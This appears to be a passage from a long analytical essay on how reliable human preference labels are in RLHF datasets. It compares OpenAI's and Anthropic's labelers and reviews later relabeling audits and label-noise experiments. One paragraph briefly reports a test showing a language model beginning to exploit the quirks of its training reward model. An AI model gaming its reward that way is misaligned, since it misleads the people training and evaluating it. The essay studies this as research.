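| Sample | 100 questions | Pairs from one model | Not described | About 320 pairs |
| Raw agreement | 38 ± 5% or 46% | 77 ± 2% | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 63% |
| Corrected | 0.17 or 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

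The number of training labels is also hard to compare. InstructGPT's rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many outputs labelers usually ranked. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, but a person can produce it with about 19 well-chosen comparisons, which determine the other 17. So it contains much less information than 36 separate judgments.

### Why the agreement rates don't form a ranking

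Bai and colleagues called their 63% agreement poor compared with OpenAI's two recent papers. But InstructGPT's 72.6% is a different measure, the rate at which two labelers agreed with each other. The comparison with the 2020 summaries is fairer, though the 73% for the training data as a whole is the better figure to use, and it makes the gap with Anthropic ten points rather than fourteen.

A ten-point gap could come from the choice of pairs alone. In the 2020 project, agreement between labelers fell from 71% to 60% when the summaries came from a better model. Anthropic's 320 pairs seem to have been unusually hard.

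Ties could also affect the comparison, because OpenAI's researchers could decline to choose and Bai and colleagues don't mention whether theirs could. If theirs had to guess on one pair in ten, they would have matched the crowdworker on half of those. Removing the guesses would raise the 63% to about 64%, so ties probably explain little of the gap.

### A simple error model

A percentage is easier to interpret as an estimate of how often one person is right. Suppose that every pair has a better answer, that one person picks it with probability p and another with probability q, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

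agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This is the two-option version of the rule used on the 2019 figures, and it can also be written as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

In the 2020 project, two researchers agreed 73% of the time. If each had the same probability p of picking the better summary, then (2p − 1)² = 0.46, and p is about 84%. Two labelers agreed on 72% of the training data, so by the same calculation each labeler was right about 83% of the time. A researcher and a labeler should then agree about 72.5% of the time, and the reported figure was 73 ± 3%.

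Voting is a harder test of the formula, which wasn't fitted to voting results. If each labeler is right 83% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 92% of the time and should match a researcher on 79% of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues reported a rise from 72% to 77%, so voting helped a little less than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that labelers tend to make the same mistakes on difficult pairs, which a vote can't correct when most of the voters share them.

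The appendix to the 2020 paper has data for four more checks. For pairs of summaries from each of four models, it reports how often two labelers agreed and how often a labeler matched the majority of a group of at least three others. The predictions below are calculated only from the agreement rate between two labelers and assume groups of three. The margins are standard errors.

| Source of both summaries | Two labelers | Labeler and majority, predicted | Labeler and majority, reported |
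|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, Reddit | 68.6% | 74.4% | 74.4 ± 2.0% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, Reddit | 70.8% | 76.9% | 73.1 ± 2.9% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback, Reddit | 60.4% | 64.5% | 66.0 ± 7.6% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, news | 66.9% | 72.5% | 74.5 ± 6.8% |

All four predictions are compatible with the reported rates, though the margins in the last two rows are too wide to rule out much. The first row is more informative, because agreement with a majority vote was nearly six points higher than agreement with a single labeler. It would have been no higher if half the pairs had been obvious and the other half pure matters of taste on which labelers split evenly.

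The error model is less accurate when it predicts agreement with researchers. On the pairs in the first row, it predicts that a single labeler will match a researcher 71% of the time and that a majority vote of three labelers will do so 77% of the time. The reported rates were 77.7% and 84.4%. The predicted improvement from voting is about right, but both predictions are about seven points too low. Chance could explain part of this gap, since the agreement rate between researchers has a standard error of four points. The pairs used to measure that rate may also have been harder to judge.

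### What 63% implies about the crowdworkers

Applying the error model to Anthropic requires a figure for how reliable its researchers were, which Bai and colleagues didn't publish. If we use OpenAI's 84%, crowdworkers picked the better reply about 69% of the time. That estimate depends heavily on the 84%, which comes from different researchers judging Reddit summaries.

If a labeler is right with probability q, their labels favor the better answer by an average margin of 2q − 1. The random scatter around that average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed to see the margin equally clearly is proportional to 1 / (2q − 1)². By this measure, one label from an OpenAI labeler who is right 83% of the time is worth about three from a crowdworker who is right 69% of the time.

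The next table shows the same calculation under other assumptions about Anthropic's researchers. The last column gives the number of OpenAI's summary labels equivalent to the 162,000 HH comparisons. OpenAI had 64,832 of these labels.

| Researchers right | Crowdworkers right | HH labels worth one summary label | HH dataset in summary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 6.5 | 25,000 |
| 84% | 69% | 3.0 | 54,000 |
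| 75% | 75% | 1.7 | 96,000 |
| 70% | 82% | 1.0 | 156,000 |

With the borrowed 84%, Anthropic's larger dataset and OpenAI's cleaner one contain about the same amount of information. That is roughly what Bai and colleagues hoped for when they chose diverse data over heavier checks. But the other rows are also possible, and they put Anthropic's total anywhere from well under half of OpenAI's to more than twice as much.

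The squared margin is also only a rule of thumb, and it works best when labels are not much better than guesses. If crowdworkers who were each right 69% of the time voted on the same pair, it would take five of them, not the three the rule gives, for the majority to be right 83% of the time. But Anthropic spread its labels over different pairs instead of collecting votes on each one, and the reward model combined the labels.

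Anthropic's reward model offers a check on the crowdworkers' accuracy that doesn't depend on the researchers. Even a reward model that always picked the better reply would match a crowdworker only when the crowdworker was right. On the helpfulness comparisons, the formula that Bai and colleagues fitted implies that their largest model matched the crowdworkers about 72% of the time. If its errors were independent of the crowdworkers' errors, the crowdworkers must have been right at least 72% of the time, and more often if the model was imperfect. One OpenAI label would then be worth at most 2.3 crowdworker labels. The 69% may therefore be too low for the dataset as a whole, which fits the suspicion that the 320 pairs were unusually hard.

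InstructGPT shows how much a reward model's own errors can matter. Its reward model predicted labelers' choices 72.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as two labelers agreed with each other. Under the error model, both the labelers and the reward model were right about 83% of the time. Anthropic's reward model had similar accuracy, so it too could have been no better than its crowdworkers, with both right 83% of the time.

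### Where the error model breaks down

All these calculations assume that researchers and labelers are looking for the same thing. If crowdworkers share a preference that the researchers would call a mistake, a reward model can learn it, and its agreement with the crowdworkers still counts as reliability.

The 63% is consistent with such an explanation too. Suppose Anthropic's crowdworkers were as consistent as OpenAI's labelers, each making their own group's typical choice 83% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers were right by their own standard 84% of the time. If the crowdworkers and researchers wanted different replies on about one pair in five, they would agree 63% of the time.

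If the disagreement came from random error alone, a vote of hundreds of crowdworkers would match a researcher about 84% of the time. If it came from a different preference on one pair in five, the same vote would match a researcher only about 70% of the time, and hiring more crowdworkers would not raise that figure. In that case it makes little sense to equate three crowdworkers' labels with one of OpenAI's, because tripling the number of labels would only give a more precise measure of the crowdworkers' preferences.

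The agreement rates on the training data for OpenAI's summaries are what we would expect if researchers and labelers wanted different summaries on only 1–3% of pairs. But OpenAI had kept people who agreed with its researchers and trained them with examples of the researchers' choices. The error model may fit these labelers well because the people it would not have fit were no longer among them.

Bai and colleagues tested how reliable their reward models were by splitting their data in half, training a reward model on each half, and then training a language model to score well on one of the two. Both reward models gave the language model rising scores at first. After about 150,000 training samples the scores diverged, and the reward model used in training gave the higher ones. The test can therefore reveal when a language model has begun to exploit the quirks of one reward model. But it would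 miss a taste the crowdworkers shared, because both halves of the data came from them. If they all liked confident answers, both reward models would have scored such answers highly, and the scores would have risen together.

### One lab, two sets of labels

Most of the difficulties so far come from comparing two labs with different models and methods. Anthropic removed some of them in an experiment that used both its own HH data and OpenAI's summary comparisons. Bai and colleagues rewrote each Reddit example as a short conversation in which a person asks for a summary and the assistant provides one, then trained reward models of several sizes on the HH data, on the summary data and on a mixture of the two.

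They plotted the resulting accuracies but stated no percentages. They concluded that large reward models trained on the mixture did as well on each kind of comparison as models trained on that kind alone.

The evidence that OpenAI's screened labelers and Anthropic's unscreened crowdworkers had compatible standards is weak, because a reward model can easily distinguish a request for a summary from an ordinary conversation. Bai and colleagues suggested that their models handled helpfulness and red-teaming data by first identifying the kind of data and then scoring it accordingly. A large model could likewise apply one group's standard to summaries and the other's to everything else.

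Each test measured how well a reward model predicted the choices of the people whose labels it was trained on, so a difference in accuracy would not show whose labels were better. A model trained on consistent but odd preferences would have scored well. Many of OpenAI's pairs also compared a human-written summary with a model's, which is an easier choice than one between two replies from the same chat assistant.

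Reward model accuracy rose fairly smoothly with model size on the helpfulness data, but on the summary data it changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. Bai and colleagues thought this might be because a model with about 6 billion parameters had written the summaries. Perhaps a reward model needs to be about as capable as the writer to detect the writer's mistakes. If so, accuracy differences that seem to reflect label quality in such a test are partly due to the reward model's size.

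OpenAI's own measurements can be set beside Anthropic's formula, which assumes a steady increase in accuracy with model size and amount of data.

| Change | Accuracy gained, summaries | Accuracy gained, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many comparisons | 1.1 points | 1.0 points |
| A reward model twice as large | 1.8 points | 0.5 points |

The helpfulness column assumes that Anthropic's formula uses natural logarithms. Noisy labels should shrink these gains, because a reward model's correct prediction counts as an error when the test label is wrong. If crowdworkers were right 69% of the time and OpenAI's labelers 83%, the same improvement in a reward model would raise its measured accuracy only about 0.6 times as much on Anthropic's data as on OpenAI's. Doubling the data produced nearly equal gains on both, which is mild evidence against a large difference in noise. But the gains also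 depend on how quickly each task can be learned. OpenAI tested between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, all of summaries, while Anthropic's conversations could be about anything.

Neither lab ran a direct test, which would have involved giving both groups of labelers the same pairs, training a reward model on each group's labels, and scoring both models against a third group's labels.

### What the labs got for their money

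OpenAI paid for control over its labeling, and Stiennon and colleagues described their data collection as expensive compared with earlier work. If the "thousands" of labeler hours they reported means 2,000 to 10,000, each of the 64,832 comparisons took two to nine minutes. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, each would have cost roughly 50 cents to $2.30, not counting the researchers.

Anthropic's labels were probably cheaper than OpenAI's. MTurk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five red-teaming conversations, and a conversation typically produced about four comparisons, so each comparison cost around 40 to 50 cents. That payment also covered a new prompt written by the crowdworker, whereas OpenAI's summary project took its posts from Reddit. Anthropic probably got more for its money if one of OpenAI's labels was worth only one or two of its own, but if it was worth three, most of the saving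 could disappear.

The researchers' time may have mattered more than wages. To screen labelers by agreement, researchers have to label a test set and keep labeling as the models improve, because someone's judgments on easy pairs from an old model are weak evidence of how they will judge a better one. Reading a few conversations takes less work, which suited a project that replaced its models about once a week.

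Both labs collected data much more slowly than the 2019 project, in which Scale AI's freelancers returned about 5,000 answers an hour. Anthropic's crowdworkers produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons in the roughly five weeks of the online tranche, or about 4,400 a week.

The HH dataset's clearest advantage over the summaries was variety. About two-thirds of OpenAI's Reddit posts were about relationships, which Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged was a fairly specific subject. Anthropic's crowdworkers could choose any subject they knew about. Few of their conversations were about code because most of them, Bai and colleagues thought, had little programming experience.

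InstructGPT shows that a lab can have varied prompts and still screen its labelers. Its comparison prompts came from roughly 5,000 customers, an estimate based on an average of just over five prompts each, and OpenAI accepted at most about 200 from each customer. Because customers supplied the variety, OpenAI could choose labelers for their judgment alone. Anthropic had no comparable source of prompts in this project, so its crowdworkers had to supply the conversations as well as judge the replies. That makes its decision to select them by their writing easier to understand.

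Both labs trained models that their own labelers liked. OpenAI's labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. Anthropic hired professional writers to compose an assistant's side of some conversations, and its crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues advised caution about that result, since the test didn't try to make the model fail and may not reflect real tasks. We can't tell from these percentages which workforce was better, because the models were compared with different alternatives and neither lab reported asking the other's labelers to judge its model.

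## 2023–2026: outside checks of the released labels

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on 63% of about 320 comparisons. Because Anthropic released the HH dataset, outsiders could repeat the check on a much larger scale. Few have had people relabel the comparisons, which is slow and expensive. Most have compared the crowdworkers' choices with models' choices, so their results depend on how reliable those models are.

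### Where reward models and crowdworkers disagree

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison used both methods in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024). They took eight reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a test of how well such models pick the better of two answers. For each HH comparison, they counted how many of the eight scored the crowdworker's chosen reply higher.

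| Reward models that agreed with the crowdworker | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1–3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4–7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All eight | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

On over 25% of the comparisons, at most three of the eight reward models agreed with the crowdworker, which the researchers considered a serious quality problem. But on most of these comparisons the models also disagreed with each other, so some of them would have disagreed with whichever reply the crowdworker picked.

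The 44% of comparisons on which all eight models agreed are more informative. Crowdworkers chose the same reply as the models in 84% of them (86% for helpfulness and 74% for harmlessness). These were probably the easier comparisons, so crowdworkers may have done worse on the rest.

In some of the unanimous disagreements, the crowdworker's choice is hard to defend. One user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The crowdworker rejected a reply that recommended a dog bed and toys in favor of one that suggested talking with the dog and letting it say what it needed.

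### Six sources of unreliable labels

Yeh and colleagues then drew 40 comparisons from each row of the table and had three people review all 160. Like Anthropic, they left "helpful" and "harmless" without strict definitions. But reviewers could also mark both replies as good or both as bad, and they explained every label. The more reward models had agreed with a crowdworker, the more often the reviewers did too, so the models' scores carry some information about how people judge these replies.

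The researchers looked for causes in three kinds of problem comparisons. The first column below covers labels that all eight reward models and most reviewers disagreed with. The second covers comparisons where most reviewers thought both replies were bad, and the third covers comparisons where the reviewers disagreed with each other.

| Source | Label opposed | Both replies bad | Reviewers disagreed |
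|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake by the crowdworker | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question that depends on personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different ideas of what matters in a reply | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for a good enough reply | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both replies harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both replies wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

A user said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities. The crowdworker clearly made a mistake in choosing a reply that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. Choosing between a reply that recommends shopping and one that recommends a trip to the zoo is more a matter of taste. People also differed over whether the assistant should answer at once or ask a follow-up question first.

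The 64% is a share of the comparisons in that column, not an error rate for the whole dataset. The column's percentages fit a total of 33 comparisons, of which 21 were clear mistakes. Those 21 are about half of the 40 labels the researchers had sampled from the group no reward model agreed with. This group makes up 7% of the dataset, so its clear mistakes would be roughly 4% of all HH labels. The true total is probably higher, because the researchers didn't search the other groups for mistakes in the same way.

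Yeh and colleagues also argued that without a "both are bad" option, crowdworkers had to choose at random between two bad replies. This is somewhat overstated, because one bad reply can be worse than another, crowdworkers could mark such replies as nearly equal, and Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences.

### What a disagreement proves

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues looked for doubtful labels by training ten reward models on the HH data itself, each with the comparisons in a different order. For each comparison, they averaged the ten models' score gaps between the chosen and rejected replies. The average gap was negative for about 25% of the training comparisons, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected reply higher despite having trained on the opposite label. The researchers suspected that many of these labels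 were wrong.

A good reward model's scores will conflict with many labels even if nobody has made a mistake. If crowdworkers split 75 to 25 on some kind of comparison because their tastes differ, a perfectly trained reward model will score the majority's reply higher, which conflicts with a quarter of the labels.

As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the held-out comparisons. It agreed with the crowdworker on 16% of the 500 comparisons with the lowest average gap, 54% of those with a gap near zero, and 96% of those with the highest gap. The 16% is good evidence that the method finds labels another strong model would reject. The 54% suggests that in many comparisons neither reply is better. In one of these, a user wanted a running routine, and the two replies asked what kind of running and what kind of program the user had in mind.

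Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on corrected labels. These models predicted the original held-out labels less well than models trained without the corrections. The researchers attributed this to the uncorrected models' overfitting to noise, but learning one set of random errors doesn't help a model predict a new set. More likely, some of the labels they had changed were right, or followed a pattern that crowdworkers repeated, such as a shared taste. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions.

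Another reason for caution is that the right choice in the HH dataset's harmlessness data is often the less helpful reply. The rankings of an outside reward model that gives more weight to helpfulness would therefore contradict some correct harmlessness labels. This may partly explain why 39% of those labels matched at most three of the eight reward models, compared with 21% of the helpfulness labels.

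*RLCD* (2023) gives an example of why low agreement can be hard to interpret. On harmlessness prompts, a preference model trained on a language model's labels agreed with people less often than chance. Yet the larger chat model trained this way avoided harm reasonably well, while the smaller one seemed fairly ineffective. The paper says the human labels may also have contained errors or biases.

### Students label 720 comparisons again

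In the main experiment of *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students relabel 720 HH comparisons, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. After an hour of training, the students judged the "quality" of the replies, a term the instructions deliberately left undefined. Two students judged each comparison. At separate times, each student rated single replies from 1 to 5 and chose between the two replies, with the option of choosing neither.

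| Two students' verdicts | Separate ratings | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict, including "neither" | 54% | 59% |
| Opposite replies preferred | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Choosing between two replies is the standard method in RLHF, partly because researchers expect it to be more reliable than rating. Here it was hardly more consistent than rating. But the students rated a fixed set of replies, so they didn't face the problem OpenAI had in 2019, when ratings drifted as the model changed.

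The students chose neither reply about 20% of the time. The published rates imply that when both students had a preference, they chose the same reply about 72% of the time. If they had guessed whenever they had no preference, they would have agreed on about 66% of all comparisons, close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. So the 63% may be due more to difficult comparisons than to careless crowdworkers, unless the students were careless too.

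Students who judged the same comparison in both formats gave the same verdict only 60% of the time, and preferred opposite replies 12% of the time. Two different students preferred opposite replies not much more often, 14–19% of the time. Much of the disagreement would therefore have occurred even if everyone had the same taste, although the change of format may have caused some of the reversals. Few comparisons were inherently difficult, since those that divided students in one format usually didn't divide them in the other.

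Dsouza and Kovatchev don't report how often the students agreed with the original crowdworkers, so their experiment can't show how many HH labels are wrong. But they published their data, so others could work it out.

They also labeled the comparisons with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, mainly by checking which reply each model predicted better. The models' labels agreed with one another far more than the students' labels did, with a weighted kappa above 0.8 in most pairings, but agreed only moderately with the students' labels. If reward models also share biases, eight of them provide much less evidence than eight independent judges. Yeh and colleagues' reward models were more varied than these language models, since they disagreed among themselves on 56% of comparisons.

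### An audit with the models of 2026

A more recent check looked for labels that conflict with those on similar prompts. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, worked through the 160,800 HH training comparisons at Google as follows:

1. For each comparison, they found the 15 others with the most similar prompts.
2. They measured how probable a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, considered the crowdworker's choice, first on its own and then after seeing each similar comparison with its label.
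3. They flagged the 8,500 comparisons where these shifts were most unusual for the neighborhood.
4. They gave each flagged comparison to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, together with the neighbor that conflicted with it most. The instructions were to report an error only if a label was objectively wrong, and to leave toss-ups alone.

Gemini judged 32.4% of the flagged labels wrong. For comparison, the researchers put 1,490 randomly chosen labels through the same last step, and Gemini judged 14.9% of them wrong. In other random samples from the dataset, the rate was as high as 19.7%.

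One rejected label comes from a conversation with a user who had been drinking and wanted to drive. The crowdworker is recorded as preferring a reply that suggested a test drive over one that recommended a bus or an Uber. If this came from the red-teaming task, the crowdworker could have clicked on the wrong reply by mistake. Red-teamers had to click on the more harmful reply, and the released data marks the other one as preferred, so someone who forgot this and clicked on the safer reply would have produced this label.

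Other rejected labels may not be mistakes. Gemini's instructions ranked harmlessness above helpfulness, but Anthropic had asked the crowdworkers who produced the helpfulness data to choose the more helpful and honest reply. They could have followed those instructions correctly and still chosen a reply that Gemini's instructions ranked lower.

Other models' verdicts often differed from Gemini's. Song and colleagues repeated the last step on the dataset's test comparisons with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Any two of the three models agreed on 60–68% of the cases, and all three agreed on 48%. If each verdict was a simple yes or no, correcting for chance gives pairwise agreement of 0.20 to 0.36, similar to the 0.26 for Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers in 2022. Gemini marked 191 labels as wrong, at least two models marked 118, and all three marked only 38. The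 researchers attribute the disagreement mostly to differences in strictness, but the estimated error rate still depends heavily on the choice of model.

### Whether cleaning the labels helps

If many labels are wrong, correcting them should produce better models. Yeh and colleagues reversed every label that no reward model agreed with and removed harmlessness comparisons when only one to three reward models agreed with the label. These changes affected about 15% of the dataset. They trained the language model Llama-3-8B on the original and cleaned versions with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o judged the cleaned model's answers to be at least as good as the original model's 77% of the time. With three other training methods, the figure was 71–73%.

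These figures count ties in favor of cleaning and come from a model's judgments. The researchers also report that accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but the 83% appears to come from a test set they had cleaned the same way. If the original model had been wrong about every comparison they reversed or removed, it would have scored 86% on the cleaned test set without retraining.

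Wang and colleagues' evidence has a similar problem. They sorted the training data by average score gap, divided it into tenths, and trained a reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on held-out comparisons, and reversing the labels in those tenths fixed this. But the researchers had selected these comparisons because the labels disagreed with ten reward models trained on the whole dataset. Labels from a minority with unusual tastes would have had the same effect. The quality of the finished chat models is a fairer test. In GPT-4 Turbo's ratings, they improved significantly on harmful prompts and less on requests for help.

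Song and colleagues made far fewer changes, reversing 2,890 labels and deleting 974 comparisons, about 2.4% of the data. In one training run for each version, this raised accuracy on the original test labels from 68.45% to 68.96%. On the 142 test comparisons whose labels Gemini had reversed, the best cleaned model gained 3.5 points, or five comparisons, though further runs with different random seeds also favored cleaning.

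Even the model trained on the uncleaned data chose the same reply as Gemini on 69% of those 142 comparisons. It had apparently learned a better standard from the rest of the dataset than these labels reflect.

### The missing checks of OpenAI's labels

OpenAI released its comparisons of summaries, but nobody seems to have published a human relabeling of them. The closest substitute is an experiment that used both labs' data. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained some models on the original human labels and others on labels that Google's PaLM 2 had produced for the same comparisons, then asked people to judge the models.

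| Measure | Starting model | Human labels | PaLM 2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

Replacing OpenAI's summary labels or Anthropic's helpfulness labels with PaLM 2's made no significant difference, but replacing Anthropic's harmlessness labels made the model considerably safer. This suggests that harmlessness is the weaker half of Anthropic's data, and it is better evidence than the reward models' votes because people judged the results. It doesn't prove the harmlessness labels were wrong, since PaLM 2's labels may have favored refusals more, and the evaluators rated these replies only for harm.

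The experiment also can't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's labels were more accurate. When Lee and colleagues measured how often PaLM 2 agreed with people, they kept only the summary comparisons in which the labeler had been highly confident. They didn't filter the HH data this way, so the summaries had an advantage.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, also used both datasets, but they took the original human labels as correct, whereas Yeh and colleagues had usually suspected the labeler when a model disagreed. A language model labeled every comparison, a reward model helped to find its likely mistakes, and the researchers corrected these with the original labels. Using only 6–7% of the human labels, they matched the accuracy of the fully human-labeled data. Their final models did better than ones trained on all the human labels, which would be surprising if every human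 label had been right.

None of these studies covers InstructGPT's comparisons, many of which used OpenAI customers' prompts and which OpenAI doesn't appear to have released. Outsiders have therefore been able to check the work of Anthropic's crowdworkers but not that of the labelers OpenAI chose with its screening test. The HH data has a long list of known faults partly because Anthropic published it, and we can't tell whether a similar audit of InstructGPT's labels would find fewer.

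## 2023–2026: tests of screening and what later projects chose

Other researchers have tested screening on labelers they recruited themselves. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tried it on MTurk workers who judged summaries. They started with 200 workers in the United States, all with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, and gave them two hurdles:

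1. Workers learned six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a summary was faithful to the article, and applied them to three summaries. The researchers compared the answers with their own and let through people who made at most one mistake. The last question also told workers to ignore the task and pick particular answers, which caught anyone who wasn't reading.
2. The remaining workers scored 40 summaries from 1 to 10 for how well they captured the important information. This took about an hour, and anyone who finished passed.

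Only 26 people passed the first test, and 12 passed both. Finding them cost $514, or about $43 each. The researchers then gave them and other groups a new task, scoring how much information pairs of summaries had in common. They measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Group | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Eight workers who had passed both steps | 0.534 |
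| Eight workers from CloudResearch, a recruiting service | 0.513 |
| 276 MTurk workers who had taken no test | 0.080 |
| The same 276, after software dropped about 80% as unreliable | 0.380 |

In OpenAI's InstructGPT comparison, by contrast, the unscreened labelers had agreed with each other slightly more than the screened ones. The difference is probably due to who applied. OpenAI found its unscreened labelers through the same vendors as its screened ones, while 62 of the 200 MTurk workers failed the attention check. Excluding those 62 raised average agreement on the first test from 0.25 to 0.41, and the attention check didn't depend on anyone's opinion of a summary.

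Some careless workers still passed the tests. One who passed both steps had submitted most of the scores in less time than it takes to read the articles.

It is unclear whether the screening brought workers closer to experts. On 50 questions from the last task, the screened workers' scores had a correlation of 0.03 with the experts' (95% confidence interval −0.61 to 0.65), while GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.83 (0.41 to 0.96). To pass the screening, the workers had matched the researchers' answers to yes-or-no questions about things like grammar, which may be a poor guide to how they would score shared information.

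### How much noise training can take

Screening is worth more if wrong labels do a lot of damage. To measure the damage, several groups have reversed labels on purpose. Suppose a share q of people prefer answer A, and researchers flip a share p of all labels at random. A then wins in a share

q′ = 1/2 + (1 − 2p)(q − 1/2)

of the labels. If 90% of people prefer A and 30% of labels are flipped, A still wins 66% of the time. A reward model with enough data should therefore still rank A first, only with less confidence.

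Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found roughly this pattern in the HH dataset and three others. They concluded that reward models hold up until 30–40% of labels are flipped, while their predicted probabilities move towards 50%. That conclusion is generous for HH, where four reward models kept between 79% and 93% of their best accuracy with 30% of labels flipped. If the best was 70%, keeping 79% of it leaves about 55%, close to guessing. The predicted probabilities of HH-trained models also moved towards 50% faster than most, which the researchers took as a sign that the original labels were already noisier.

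The next table shows the accuracy of ordinary reward models in experiments from *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025). Skywork-Reward is a smaller, carefully curated dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | HH labels | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| HH | RewardBench | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

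Flipping a fifth of the labels lowered the RewardBench score by 14 points for the curated dataset and by less than one point for HH. The curated dataset's score fell further partly because its labels were cleaner to begin with. HH also has about twice as many comparisons, which gives random errors more chance to cancel out.

Reward-model accuracy can understate how much flipped labels harm the finished chat model. In a simulation by the same researchers, a language model trained with a reward model built on unflipped labels had a win rate of 74.3% on helpfulness prompts. With 30% of the labels flipped, the win rate was 48.7%, and quality began to fall late in training.

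In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested finished models more systematically, using OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They trained a large reward model on each dataset, treated its choices as the truth, corrupted some of them, and trained a smaller language model on the result with DPO. Up to 30% noise, each extra ten points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20–30 points. Training still improved the model slightly at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%.

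Under the simple error model, OpenAI's summary labelers were wrong on about 17% of pairs and Anthropic's crowdworkers on about 31%, if Anthropic's researchers were as reliable as OpenAI's. On Gao and colleagues' curve, a difference of that size lowers the win rate by perhaps ten points when the number of comparisons is the same. Anthropic had more comparisons, which would make up for some of that loss.

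Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise: random flips, errors concentrated on close pairs, and errors in judging each answer's quality. All did about the same damage. But all three add errors to a single standard, and none reproduces a preference that labelers share, like that of the 2019 labelers who rewarded copied sentences. The experiments therefore measure the harm from careless labeling, but not the harm from disagreements that only a comparison with researchers would reveal.

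The best remedy also depends on the kind and amount of noise. Gao and colleagues found that dropping low-confidence pairs helped with some kinds, although OpenAI had gained nothing in 2020 from dropping its weaker workers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulated data with 5–38% of labels wrong and found that the standard reward-model formula beat a plain classifier only when fewer than 10% were wrong, which is probably true of few human datasets.

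### Checking people against themselves

A lab can also look for careless labelers without consulting its researchers, by asking the same question twice. This repeat test would remove Xavier but not Yasmin, although the two invented labelers scored equally on the researchers' test. Xavier's mistakes were random, so he would match his own earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while Yasmin, who simply preferred short answers, would always match hers.

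Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15–20 repeats before judging anyone. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. But a person who always picks the longer answer would pass this check.

Real raters can be extremely inconsistent. In PRISM, a 2024 dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a routine greeting three times and scored the replies 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 out of 100 for harm and a reworded version 0. On such pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

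Their most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It rests on a dataset that Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, built to study disagreement. A hundred people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues scored each rater like this:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within one theme / average variance in random groups of that person's ratings

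They split the raters at the median for consistency, repeatedly drew five people per prompt, and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 28 of 150 prompts, almost exactly the headline figure. Filtering out the inconsistent raters alone seems to have changed about 11% of the verdicts.

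Even 11% may overstate the effect on ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts. Each verdict also came from only five raters, so removing a random half of the raters would flip some verdicts.

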